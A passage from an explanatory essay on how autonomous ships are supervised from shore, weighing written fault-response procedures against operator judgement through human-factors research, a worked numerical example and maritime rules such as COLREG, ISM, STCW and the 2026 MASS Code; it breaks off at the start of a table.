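# Written Procedures and Operator Judgement in the Remote Supervision of Autonomous Ships

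## How ships are supervised from shore and what happens when something fails

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026 and has not yet made mandatory. The term covers both a ship that sails with most of its crew while an engineer on land monitors the machinery and a ship with nobody on board. To qualify, a ship must have technology that augments or replaces work the crew on board would otherwise do; more automation alone is not enough.

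A remote operator ashore usually supervises an autonomous ship. The operator works in a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. When a pump fails on an uncrewed ship, no engineer is aboard to inspect it, so the operator has to diagnose the fault and respond through screens and a data link.

A company can prepare its operators for failures by writing fault-response procedures, each a sequence of checks and actions for a given fault or alarm. It can also rely on operator judgement, where a trained person diagnoses the problem and decides what to do when no instruction determines the answer. Most centres use both, and the mix matters most when nobody foresaw the failure or it raises no alarm.

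### Inside a remote operations centre

The IMO expects a centre to have secure premises, a reliable link to the ship, tested systems, enough qualified people and tamper-proof storage for its data. A breakdown at the centre should not endanger the ship. Operators should be able to tell from the control station, the desk where they work, how good the link is, which systems respond to commands from shore, and which location has control. Only one location may have control at a time.

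Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs a remote supervision centre at Horten in Norway. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the desks reproduce what a crew has on board (alarms, camera feeds, drawings of the ship's layout) and add newer graphic displays. The developers are now working on simpler "traffic light" summaries that need little attention. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes a similar design from the SEAMLESS research project. The crew ashore normally sees only the most critical information about each ship, but when one gets into difficulty, the screens switch to a full picture of it.

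Screens do not convey what a crew feels on board, so a remote operation centre needs some substitute for it. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) interviewed seafarers and observed them at work for *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). They found that many navigators judge a ship's behaviour in confined waters partly by how it feels underfoot. Ferry crews sometimes scrape along the fenders on purpose when leaving a sheltered berth, because they know the wind is about to catch the ship, and they gauge the contact by camera and by touch.

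Jung and colleagues staff their model centre with navigators, engineers and a system administrator, under senior navigators and senior engineers. They expect engine controls to merge with the bridge equipment, so that one operator receives both navigational and machinery data and handles engine alarms. Harder technical problems would go to a specialist.

### From monitoring to direct control

An operator's work at the desk varies by the hour. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) lists the four operator control modes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. In navigation, an operator might change the voyage plan under strategic control, order a new course or speed under tactical control, and personally move the rudder and thrusters under direct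 control. The seafarers whom Jung and colleagues consulted said the work is least demanding on the open sea.

Monitoring can be active or passive. Roughly, an active monitor keeps watching, while a passive one waits for an alert. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from EMSA's risk-assessment tool for autonomous ships. Rødseth and Wennersberg favour passive monitoring. They argue that an operator watching a single ship on which nothing happens will lose track of the situation anyway, so the system should alert the operator when help is needed and leave them free between alerts.

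Rødseth and Wennersberg consider it safe to let the automation run unwatched only while T_DL > T_MR. T_MR is the longest time an operator needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely, and T_DL is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. If the only people available are asleep on board, T_MR might be twenty minutes, and the automation has to predict at least that far ahead, which may be feasible in fair weather on the open sea. For an operator at a desk ashore, they think T_MR is very likely less than a minute. The support for that figure is weak. It rests on car-driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, and on a control room like the one proposed in MUNIN, a research project on unmanned ships, where each operator has at most six ships and passes complicated incidents to back-office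 colleagues.

The condition also depends on the automation noticing the problem. In a handover, the automation detects the problem and passes control to the operator, whereas in a takeover the operator detects it and takes control unprompted. No alert marks the start of the response time in a takeover, and an operator whom the automation has freed for other work may not be watching the ship that has the problem.

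### Operations running in 2026

The clearest figures on how many ships one operator supervises come from Massterly in Horten. It received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025, extended this to two vessels per operator in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, one technician supervised the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the grocery retailer ASKO's electric barges *Marit* and *Therese*. The routes are short. Kongsberg lists them as Herøya to Brevik for the container ship and Moss to Horten for the barges.

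Only the chief engineer's job has moved ashore. Kongsberg obtained approval in principle for this from DNV, a classification society (a body that checks ships against technical rules). The engineer ashore can monitor and control power management, ballast water and deck machinery on all three vessels, but does not sail them. Bridge crews stayed on board during the trial and talked with the engineer throughout the shift. *Marit*, built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board, still carried two people in July 2026 while awaiting final approval, Krogness reports. The ratio of three ships to one operator therefore applies only to the chief engineer's job, with crews on board, and is half of what the MUNIN concept allows.

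Smaller craft have gone further. Horten is also the designated control site for *Reach Remote 1*, an uncrewed 24-metre seabed survey and inspection vessel that Kongsberg has delivered. In Singapore, the survey company OMS opened a centre for its long-range uncrewed vessels in September 2026. According to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), its pilots are certified master mariners who keep a continuous watch. This is close to the opposite of what Rødseth and Wennersberg recommend. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive of the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity, describes several uncrewed surveillance vessels working at once in the Middle East under a single centre, whose operators "intervene when required". Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, sees the industry moving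 from one operator per vessel towards one operator for several.

Large cargo ships are well behind other uncrewed craft. Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) cites a count of 825 commercial designs and prototypes of uncrewed and autonomous craft worldwide, including underwater vehicles, but treats the crewless ocean-going cargo ship as a longer-term prospect. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a project, begun in June 2026, that is studying whether the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could be left empty during quiet ocean passages. The partners have not yet worked out where the boundary between a manned and an unmanned bridge should lie.

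### One fault, step by step

Suppose an uncrewed coastal cargo ship has two steering pumps, either of which can turn the rudder. Its operational envelope is the documented set of capabilities and limits within which the whole ship may operate. These include the permitted area, wind and wave limits, data link coverage and traffic density. The envelope also covers partial breakdowns that the designers could reasonably foresee. In this case, if one pump fails, the ship may continue on the other at reduced speed, away from busy water.

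If one steering pump fails, the steering system no longer works as designed, but the ship as a whole is still inside its envelope. The IMO calls this a degraded state. The operator receives an alert that the ship no longer has a spare pump, then slows the ship down and keeps it clear of traffic. Jung and colleagues expect that all but minor repairs will have to wait for port, so the degraded state may last a while.

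Then the other pump fails. The ship cannot steer, so it has left its envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state. The designers may have provided one or more of these, such as stopping the engine and dropping anchor, or holding position with thrusters. The ship reports the change to the operator. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that a fallback state only has to keep the risk tolerable, even if a safer condition is possible, and that a human will most likely have to intervene to return the ship to normal. They also distinguish a fallback state from the planned transfer of control to an operator, which is part of normal operation and happens inside the envelope.

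If the anchor then drags and the ship drifts towards rocks, the fallback state has failed and the operator turns to a contingency plan, which the IMO reserves for deviations beyond any predefined fallback. The plan might be to request a tug, warn nearby ships and message the coastal authorities. *CMOROC Appendix D* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) uses the term differently. In its process descriptions, operators open a contingency plan as soon as a malfunction occurs, whether or not the ship has tried a fallback first.

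### Scripts, goals and the mixtures between them

A company can prepare operators for a steering fault with anything from a full script to a set of goals. With a full script, the operator responds to the alarm by following a page that lists every check and action in order: confirm the rudder angle on another indicator, start the standby pump, reduce speed, warn nearby ships. Two operators with the same page should do the same things. With goals alone (protect people, stay clear of other ships, avoid running aground), a trained operator diagnoses the fault and decides what to do. A script spares a person under pressure from working everything out afresh, but it covers only what its author foresaw. An operator using judgement can also deal with problems the author did not foresee, provided that the operator has the experience and the screens show the relevant information.

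Real arrangements combine written procedures with operator judgement, and one way they divide the work is by time. In the process that Jung and colleagues propose, senior staff write contingency plans and checklists for each ship in advance and run regular drills. When something breaks, the operators start from the plan, set up a response team and take measures to bring the ship back under control. They can use their judgement in choosing those measures.

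The competence required also depends on rank. The same proposal grades competences from 1 (knowledge) to 6 (creating). A navigator at the operational level needs grade 3 in applying emergency procedures and grade 4 in identifying malfunctions and starting an immediate response. A senior navigator needs grade 5 in evaluating malfunctions and choosing suitable measures. Junior officers would therefore mostly apply procedures, while senior officers would mostly use judgement, though these are proposals for future centres, not observations of working ones.

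The response also depends on how serious the problem is. If an alarm sounds while an operator is berthing a ship, Jung and colleagues want a second person to take over the alarm and evaluate it. For a serious incident, they foresee an emergency team with its own control station, so that operators watching other ships are not interrupted. Krogness describes a similar rule, under which responsibility passes to another crew ashore when several ships have problems at once, and there "human judgment is essential". A centre can also keep written procedures but let operators depart from them. The IMO, for example, asks operators to base emergency procedures on predefined plans, "adjusted appropriately as needed".

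Finally, the automation can carry out the scripted part of the response to a failure. A fallback state is in effect a procedure that the ship executes without waiting for anyone, so the operator has to handle whatever the designers did not script.

### Was it foreseen, and did it raise an alarm?

A fault-response procedure helps only if somebody has written it and something prompts the operator to open it. The word "unexpected" does not distinguish between these conditions. An unanticipated failure is a failure, or a combination of failures, that the designers and procedure writers did not foresee. A silent failure is one that the system does not recognise, so no alarm sounds. A failure can be unanticipated, silent, both or neither.

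| | An alarm sounds | No alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | The steering gear fails, and a checklist exists | An engine part wears out, and only the sound changes |
| **Not foreseen** | Starting a thruster knocks out the position sensors | The sensors never detect an object in the ship's path |

The steering failure is the easy case for procedures. Jung and colleagues list it as a malfunction, along with blackout, loss of propulsion and failure of the remote-control system. The operator knows from the alarm which page to open, and can practise the rest in drills.

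The worn engine part is just as familiar to engineers, and a procedure for engine trouble surely exists, but the prompt to use it is missing. Jung and colleagues heard from their interviewees that technicians intuitively listen to their machines, and that a change in sound can be the first sign of trouble. With nobody on board to listen, the centre needs another way to notice such changes. A written routine can still help if it runs on a schedule instead of waiting for an alarm, for example by telling the operator to compare vibration readings every hour.

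In the thruster case, no checklist fits the fault, even though the operator has plenty of prompts. Starting a bow thruster might lower the ship's voltage enough to restart the position sensors. This would set off one alarm for low voltage and another for lost position, each with its own checklist. An operator following the lost-position checklist would switch to the backup sensor and carry on, but the backup would drop out too because the thruster would still be running. Somebody has to recognise that the two alarms have one cause. The IMO calls this kind of trouble systemic failure, which covers "unforeseen interactions or dependencies" between parts of a system.

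When the system doesn't detect an object, such as a low wooden raft at dusk, the operator gets no alert and has no written procedure to turn to. This may not count as a failure under the IMO's definition, which is the loss of an item's ability to perform its specified function, because every camera and radar may be working to specification. Neurohr and colleagues borrow a distinction from the car industry, where one ISO standard covers risks from system failures and another covers risks from performance limits and gaps in the specification. The raft fits the second category, but it still belongs with the silent failures because the operator is in the same position: the displays look normal, the ship is in danger, and only a takeover can help.

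The boundaries between the four cases can shift. Designers know that sensors miss things, but they don't foresee a particular raft in a particular light. A microphone in the engine room, with software that flags a change in sound, would alert operators to the worn part. A company that has once lost its position sensors to a thruster can add the combination to its checklists. Nobody can add an alarm or a checklist entry for the raft until someone has encountered one or thought of the possibility.

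## Theories of rules, expertise and levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists debated written rules and operator judgement in power stations and aircraft long before anyone proposed crewless cargo ships. Their theories help explain why the demands on an operator differ so much between a steering failure, a worn engine part, a thruster that disables the position sensors and an undetected raft.

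### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen distinguished three ways people control what they do. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention once a person has formed an intention. For example, a helmsman holding a course constantly makes small corrections and probably couldn't say how. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written instruction. When no rule fits, the person has to use knowledge-based behaviour, which involves stating a goal, working from a mental model of how the system functions, and testing possible plans against that model or by trial and error.

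A fault-response procedure supports rule-based behaviour. Operator judgement is harder to classify because the term covers two activities. An experienced engineer who knows at once what is wrong is also applying rules, though unwritten ones. An engineer who has never seen a similar fault has to reason from how the machinery works, which is slower and less reliable.

The same meter reading can call for skill-, rule- or knowledge-based behaviour. In Rasmussen's example, an operator holding a flow steady tracks the flowmeter as a continuous signal. If the valve is shut and the meter still shows a flow, the operator treats the reading as a sign and follows the rule for that situation, which is to recalibrate the meter. If the meter still shows a flow after recalibration, the rule no longer works, though the dial does not indicate this. The operator then has to treat the reading as a symbol, something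 to reason from, and may conclude that there is a leak.

People find it difficult to shift from following rules to reasoning from first principles. Rasmussen illustrated this with operators' testimony to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator had taken a high reading on a level gauge to mean too much water in the system, because he was interpreting it through an emergency procedure written for the accidents that the designers expected. Another described the crew looking for the proper procedure, which "has not been written, in fact". Even when people do reason from first principles, they can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once and seldom go back to try another line of thought. Rasmussen's account makes it plausible that a well-drilled crew will keep following the wrong checklist, but it does not show how often this happens. He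 thought the interference of over-learned routines very difficult to study.

The steering failure fits the rule-based level because the alarm is a sign and the operator responds by opening the matching page. Johnson, in *Rasmussen*, lists the typical errors at this level as misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule and recalling the right rule incorrectly. A checklist protects against faulty recall, but the operator can still pick the wrong checklist.

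The thruster case also begins at the rule-based level, with two alarms and a checklist for each. The operator should move beyond that level by working out what in the ship's electrical system could set off both alarms, rather than continuing to match each alarm to its checklist.

In the case of the worn engine part, the operator ashore lacks something close to skill, since an engineer on board notices the change in sound without deciding to listen for it. Once the change has been noticed, the response is ordinary rule-based work. The raft gives the operator no cue at any level, though anyone who did see it would simply alter course. Training in diagnosis would therefore help with the thruster fault, which is easy to notice but hard to understand, but would do very little about the raft, where the difficulty is noticing it.

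Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, also distinguished between events that designers have anticipated and events that operators have experienced. For example, designers may have anticipated a double steering failure that a particular operator has never seen, and that operator then depends heavily on the written procedure. Vicente and Rasmussen considered events that nobody had anticipated to be the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They cited earlier reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, in which the critical errors arose when people faced situations that designers had not, or could not have, foreseen.

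Vicente and Rasmussen's remedy is to design displays around the relationships between variables that hold as long as a system works properly. On a ship, the power that the generators produce should match what the equipment draws, and a given rudder angle and speed should produce a certain rate of turn. A fault breaks at least one such relationship, so the display can show that something is wrong even if nobody foresaw the fault. Designers usually pick a set of faults and work out what information an operator would need for each, which leaves out the faults nobody picked. A display based on relationships might show the worn engine part as extra fuel burned for the same speed, and the thruster's effect as a dip in voltage each time it starts. It would not show the raft, because everything inside the ship still works as it should.

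### What a procedure is for

People who agree that a checklist applies can still disagree about how closely to follow it. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, traced this disagreement to two models of procedures, which most organisations hold without stating them. In the first, a procedure is the best thought-out and therefore the safest way to do a job. Following it is mostly a matter of "if this happens, do that", and a company becomes safer by teaching and enforcing its procedures. In the second, procedures are resources for action. They cannot specify every circumstance in which they apply, so safety depends on people who are skilled at judging when and how to adapt them, and a company should find out why practice differs from written procedures before it tries to eliminate the differences.

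Supporters of strict compliance can point to a study for an aircraft manufacturer, which identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objected that the researchers had looked only at accidents. Uneventful flights may contain just as many deviations, in which case the finding means little. This is a good objection, but it also weakens the reviews Vicente and Rasmussen relied on. Those reviews left out occasions when operators coped with something unforeseen, so they can't establish how dangerous unforeseen events are compared with foreseen ones.

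Dekker's evidence consists of cases. In work-to-rule disputes, workers can bring a business to a halt by following every rule. Aircraft mechanics who must turn a plane round within half an hour rely on improvisation that their supervisors don't see. Crews on US aircraft carriers worked out how to operate new aircraft at sea with almost nothing written down, and kept a remarkable safety record. The cases show that strict compliance is sometimes neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. But mechanics and carrier crews practise their adaptations every day, which a remote operator dealing with a rare fault can't do.

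The crash of a passenger jet near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 is closer to a ship's emergency. The crew smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, put off the decision on fuel and insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists. The fire spread until the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker does not show that the co-pilot's plan would have saved them, and he stresses how little the pilots knew about the damage to the aircraft or the time they had left.

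Dekker describes a double bind for people who work with procedures. Others will blame them for inflexibility if they stick to a procedure that no longer fits, and for deviating if they adapt it without full knowledge and the adaptation fails. Pressure to comply makes this worse, because people then want more evidence before they depart from the procedure, and collecting it takes time. Dekker recommends training people in when and how to adapt, but concedes that nobody yet knew quite how to do it.

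Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed the literature on workplace safety rules from 1986 onwards and found the same division. They contrasted a top-down view, in which experts and managers set fixed limits for the people doing the work, with a bottom-up view, in which those people are the experts and competence is largely the ability to fit rules to varied circumstances. Top-down rules are easy to check and suit novices, who have no rules of their own yet, but a company can deal with exceptions only by making the rule book longer. The bottom-up approach handles exceptions better, but regulators can't see what is going on, newcomers struggle to learn it, and outsiders can't easily tell a skilled departure from a careless one. Hale and Borys wanted to combine the two approaches and made continual monitoring and revision of the rules central.

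The argument about novices matters more than usual in a remote operations centre. A master mariner with twenty years at sea is still new to running a ship through a screen, and so is everyone who might teach the job. There are currently hardly any of the experts that the bottom-up view presupposes.

In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) applied the two views to a Dutch air force squadron. They asked twelve members what made their work difficult and how they dealt with it, and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and compliance conflicted. The squadron had developed its own routines for 22 of these situations, and 12 of those routines broke a rule or guideline. The researchers scored 20 of the 22 routines as helping the squadron achieve its goals. Among the routines that broke rules, three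 slightly increased the safety risk and two reduced it. However, the squadron had tested only one routine for new risks and had shared only one with other units.

The result is weaker evidence for adaptation than it seems. The researchers chose this squadron because they thought it was good at inventing such routines, and they collected only situations in which following the rules had already caused a conflict. For a shipping company, the more useful finding is probably that little of this ingenuity became known outside the squadron. A company can't check whether an operator's way round an awkward procedure solves a problem or creates one if it never hears about it.

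Rules also differ in how much they leave open. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish goals, which specify an outcome; process rules, which specify how to reach a decision; and action rules, which specify what to do. For the ship with one working steering pump, "stay clear of traffic" is a goal, "assess the risk before continuing the voyage" is a process rule and "reduce speed to six knots" is an action rule. The more a company relies on action rules, the more of them it needs and the more exceptions it will meet. Emergencies still create strong pressure for action rules because there is little time to decide. Hale and colleagues add that people need expertise to devise a response in novel situations. The thruster fault is both an emergency and a novel situation, so it creates pressure for action rules but also requires expertise.

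In *The fog of work*, Hartley, Dainty and colleagues interviewed and observed people in healthcare, construction and logistics, and found that they used formal rules alongside informal know-how. Organisations tended to rely on top-down rules in controlled settings, while in changeable ones they gave experienced workers the means to develop their own practices. A remote centre is a controlled setting from which people supervise a changeable one, so the finding doesn't show whether it should rely more on rules or on operators' judgement.

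### When intuition deserves trust

The case for adapting procedures assumes that the operator's judgement is good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein, psychologists from opposing traditions, tried to establish when this is true of experts in general. Klein had studied professionals whose intuition worked, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that a person's intuition is likely to be sound if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what will happen and the person has had the opportunity to learn those regularities through practice and feedback.

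Klein's fire commanders rarely compared options. A commander recognised a type of fire, thought of one plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If nothing seemed wrong, the commander went ahead, and otherwise modified the action or considered another. This worked because the commanders had learned to recognise patterns over more than a decade. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could similarly detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues through careful interviews, found that some were missing from the medical literature, and turned them into a course for new nurses.

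The sceptical tradition has equally strong evidence. In one study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test profiles, and a researcher then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models nearly always did better than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a model, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case. This supports written procedures for foreseen faults, which recur in much the same form.

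Much of a remote operator's work meets the regularity condition. Engines wear in recurring ways and ships respond to wind and rudder according to physics, though the operator sees only the cues that sensors pick up and screens display. The bigger difficulty is that an operator who rarely intervenes gets less practice than a fire commander. If the automation works well, the operator may go months without handling a real fault. Feedback is also poor. An operator who dismisses a slightly odd vibration reading, and whose ship then arrives safely, doesn't learn whether the reading meant anything, whereas a nurse who suspects an infection can compare the suspicion with a test result.

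A centre that supervises many ships can make up some of the difference, because it will encounter more faults than any single crew and can turn each into an exercise for all its operators. Simulators may also help, since Kahneman and Klein count "virtual" experience among the sources of the fire commanders' skill. But whoever writes a simulator exercise has to think of the fault first, so simulator practice builds intuition mainly for foreseen faults, which a written procedure would already handle well. For unforeseen faults, practice in diagnosis may still improve an operator's reasoning, though reasoning takes more time than recognition.

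A centre also cannot rely on how sure its operators feel. As an officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he could predict how well each would do. He remained convinced even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity.

### What the automation leaves to people

Automation largely determines how much practice an operator gets. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) treat it as the basis of later schemes in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. At level one, a person does everything. At successive levels in the middle of the scale, the computer recommends an action, acts if the person approves, and acts unless the person vetoes it in time. At level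 seven it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level ten it ignores the person.

A single level of automation leaves out a good deal about a system, because a machine can do one part of a job and leave another to people. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The IMO's four degrees of autonomy combine how automated a ship is with where its people are: decision support for a crew on board, remote control with a crew on board, remote control without one, and full autonomy. These degrees would not describe the three-ship trial at Horten very well, because the engineer's supervision had moved ashore while the navigators remained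 on board.

In this division into functions, the choice between procedures and judgement belongs to the third function, choosing an action. The same written rule can apply whether an operator reads the steering checklist from a page, approves each step proposed on screen, or watches the ship carry out the whole sequence as a fallback state. A silent failure occurs earlier, in acquiring or analysing information, so refining how operator and machine choose an action does not reveal it. Researchers have tested how the degree of automation affects people who must step in, mostly in nuclear control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

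Engine protection on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* is an example of a high level of automation in choosing and carrying out an action. In a storm off Norway in March 2019, the ship's generators shut down automatically on signs of low lubricating oil, and the ship lost propulsion close to shore. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, written before the final accident report, Porathe (2023) compares this with level seven. He would have let the crew postpone the shutdown and risk the engines to save the ship. The shutdown rule was sensible for a problem with one generator, but apparently nobody had expected all of them to have problems at once.

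*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem with putting a person back in charge. Designers automate what they can, which tends to be the easier part of the job, and leave the rest to people, who then lose the skills they no longer use. When the automation fails, something is usually wrong enough to require unusual action, so the operator needs more skill than before but has less. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

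*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) applied her argument to shipping. Porathe's example of a bad handover is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked all three of the aircraft's speed sensors, and the flight system handed control of the fully automated aircraft to a relatively inexperienced pilot. On *Viking Sky* the automation acted without anyone's input, whereas on the airliner it disengaged and left everything to the crew. Porathe wants a ship that is always carrying out a plan, with the operator free to overrule it.

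Porathe also asks where future operators will get their experience. The first ones can bring what seafarers call seamanship from years on board, but that skill will fade at a desk, and their successors may never have had it. Shipping faced a similar problem when steam replaced sail. Cadets still needed time in commercial sailing ships to qualify as masters, and as those ships grew scarce, a Finnish shipowner manned the last big ones with apprentices who paid to serve on them. Porathe doubts that operators who have long lost the skill could steer a ship fully by hand. It might be safer for them to give the ship a heading and a speed.

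For alarms, Porathe proposes a screen that opens automatically and shows what the ship has detected, its planned action and how long the operator has to object. This roughly corresponds to the veto level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The idea came from desk research during the pandemic, without interviews or user tests. Porathe acknowledges that if the system misdiagnoses a problem, the screen will show the wrong information and waste time, and that if the system fails to detect a problem, no screen will open. He also expects that an operator busy with another ship will need minutes to catch up, whereas Rødseth and Wennersberg assumed less than one. If he is right, the automation has to predict its own difficulties correspondingly further ahead.

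### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the choice between rules and judgement depends on the mix of faults. Suppose 95% of a ship's faults are foreseen. The success rates below are also invented and are not based on any study of remote operators.

| | Foreseen faults | Unforeseen faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following procedures | 98% | 10% | 93.6% |
| Using judgement | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |

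The last column weights each success rate by how common the faults are. For procedures this gives 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936, and for judgement 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885. Procedures do better here because unforeseen faults are rare. If p is the share of foreseen faults, the two approaches are equal when 0.98p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.90p + 0.60(1 − p), which gives p = 0.50/0.58, or about 86%. Below that share, judgement does better. A company would struggle to tell whether its own share is above or below 86%, because it can't list the faults it has failed to foresee.

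Counting successes treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose instead that a mishandled unforeseen fault costs ten times as much as a mishandled foreseen one, perhaps because it more often ends in a grounding. Taking the cost of a mishandled foreseen fault as 1, the expected loss per fault is:

- procedures: 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 10 = 0.469
- judgement: 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 10 = 0.295

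The order reverses once the unforeseen fault causes a little over three times as much loss as the foreseen one, even though the success rates stay the same.

An operator who followed the procedure for every foreseen fault and used judgement for every unforeseen one would do better than one who always relied on either, with a success rate of 96.1%. But this requires knowing which kind of fault has occurred, so Dekker's double bind applies again. Suppose the operator abandons the procedure in half of the unforeseen faults but also, mistakenly, in a tenth of the foreseen ones. The success rate is then 94.1%, slightly better than always following procedures. If the operator mistakenly abandons it in a fifth of the foreseen faults, the rate drops to 93.3%, slightly worse than always following procedures. Even so, this second operator's expected loss is lower, at 0.359 against 0.469. Companies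 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to tighten compliance for the same operators, depending on whether they count incidents or losses.

All these figures apply only when somebody knows there is a fault. Suppose one fault in ten raises no alarm and nobody notices it in time, and that such faults are equally common among foreseen and unforeseen faults. Every success rate then falls by a tenth, to 84.2% for procedures and 79.7% for judgement. Even a perfect operator following a perfect procedure could not exceed 90%. Better sensors or scheduled checks could halve the share of undetected faults, which would raise the success rate for procedures to 88.9%, a gain about as large as the difference between procedures and judgement.

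## What maritime regulation asks of procedures and of operators

Maritime rules require shipping companies to use both written procedures and operator judgement. Some of these rules are decades older than remote operation and still apply to a ship with nobody on board, while others are new in the MASS Code. Regulators have set out in some detail what companies should write down, but they have been much vaguer about what operators should do in situations the written procedures don't cover.

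### Rules older than remote operation

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG) of 1972 mostly work like procedures. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the second ship keeps its course and speed. A ship that can't steer shows two red lights, one above the other, and most other vessels have to keep clear of it.

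Rule 2 limits how far anyone can rely on the other rules. Under its first paragraph, an owner, master or crew who followed the other rules may still be at fault for neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances of the case. The second paragraph requires mariners to take account of every danger and of any special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved, that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". An officer can't use this exception merely to make a neater manoeuvre, and a court may decide years later whether the danger was immediate enough.

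Rule 2 therefore puts mariners in much the same double bind that Dekker described, since they can be at fault for following a rule or for departing from it. The phrase "ordinary practice of seamen" adds a difficulty for remote operators, because it presupposes a body of shared practice that they have hardly begun to build. Too few people have done the job to establish, for example, whether a careful operator would leave the automation in charge at dusk in water where rafts are common.

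The International Safety Management (ISM) Code applies mainly to the company. The IMO adopted it in 1993, after disasters such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. A company must have procedures, plans and instructions for key operations on board, with checklists where appropriate. It must identify potential emergencies, write procedures for responding to them and hold drills. It must also identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous, and regularly test standby equipment. Hale, Borys and Adams would call most of these requirements process rules, under which each company writes its own action rules. For example, the IMO has never written a steering-failure checklist, so two companies can lawfully have quite different ones.

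The ISM Code also allows for judgement by requiring the company's safety management system to state that the master has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention. A master who thinks a checklist is making things worse can therefore set it aside. But this authority belongs to the master, and the person at the desk when an alarm sounds will often be someone else, such as the chief engineer who supervises three ships from Horten.

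The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) of 1978 gives officers on watch some latitude. Its detailed standards require a navigating officer to call the master at once in certain listed events, including a breakdown of the engines or steering gear, and whenever in doubt. But the officer must act without waiting for the master if the ship's safety requires it.

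STCW and COLREG also contain the most practical provisions for silent failures. Under STCW, officers must test the automatic pilot by hand at least once a watch, and regularly check that the ship is on the right course and that its lights work. Under COLREG, every ship must keep a proper look-out at all times by sight, hearing and any other available means. These duties apply whether or not an alarm has sounded, so a crew that performs them has a chance of noticing the raft or a drifting compass when no automatic system has flagged it.

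### What the MASS Code adds, and its legal standing

The MASS Code leaves these older instruments in place. The IMO intends the Code for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, where the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) finds that complying with other instruments is impracticable or insufficient. Autonomous ships get no privilege over conventional ones and must comply with COLREG, including Rule 2.

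The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit the date. Until the code becomes binding, almost every provision is worded as something companies "should" do, and a flag state decides how much of the code to require when it approves a ship.

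Most chapters of the code divide the work between documents prepared in advance and decisions made at the time. The table sorts the main provisions on failures this way and gives their paragraph or chapter numbers.

| Provision | Prepared in advance | Decided at the time |
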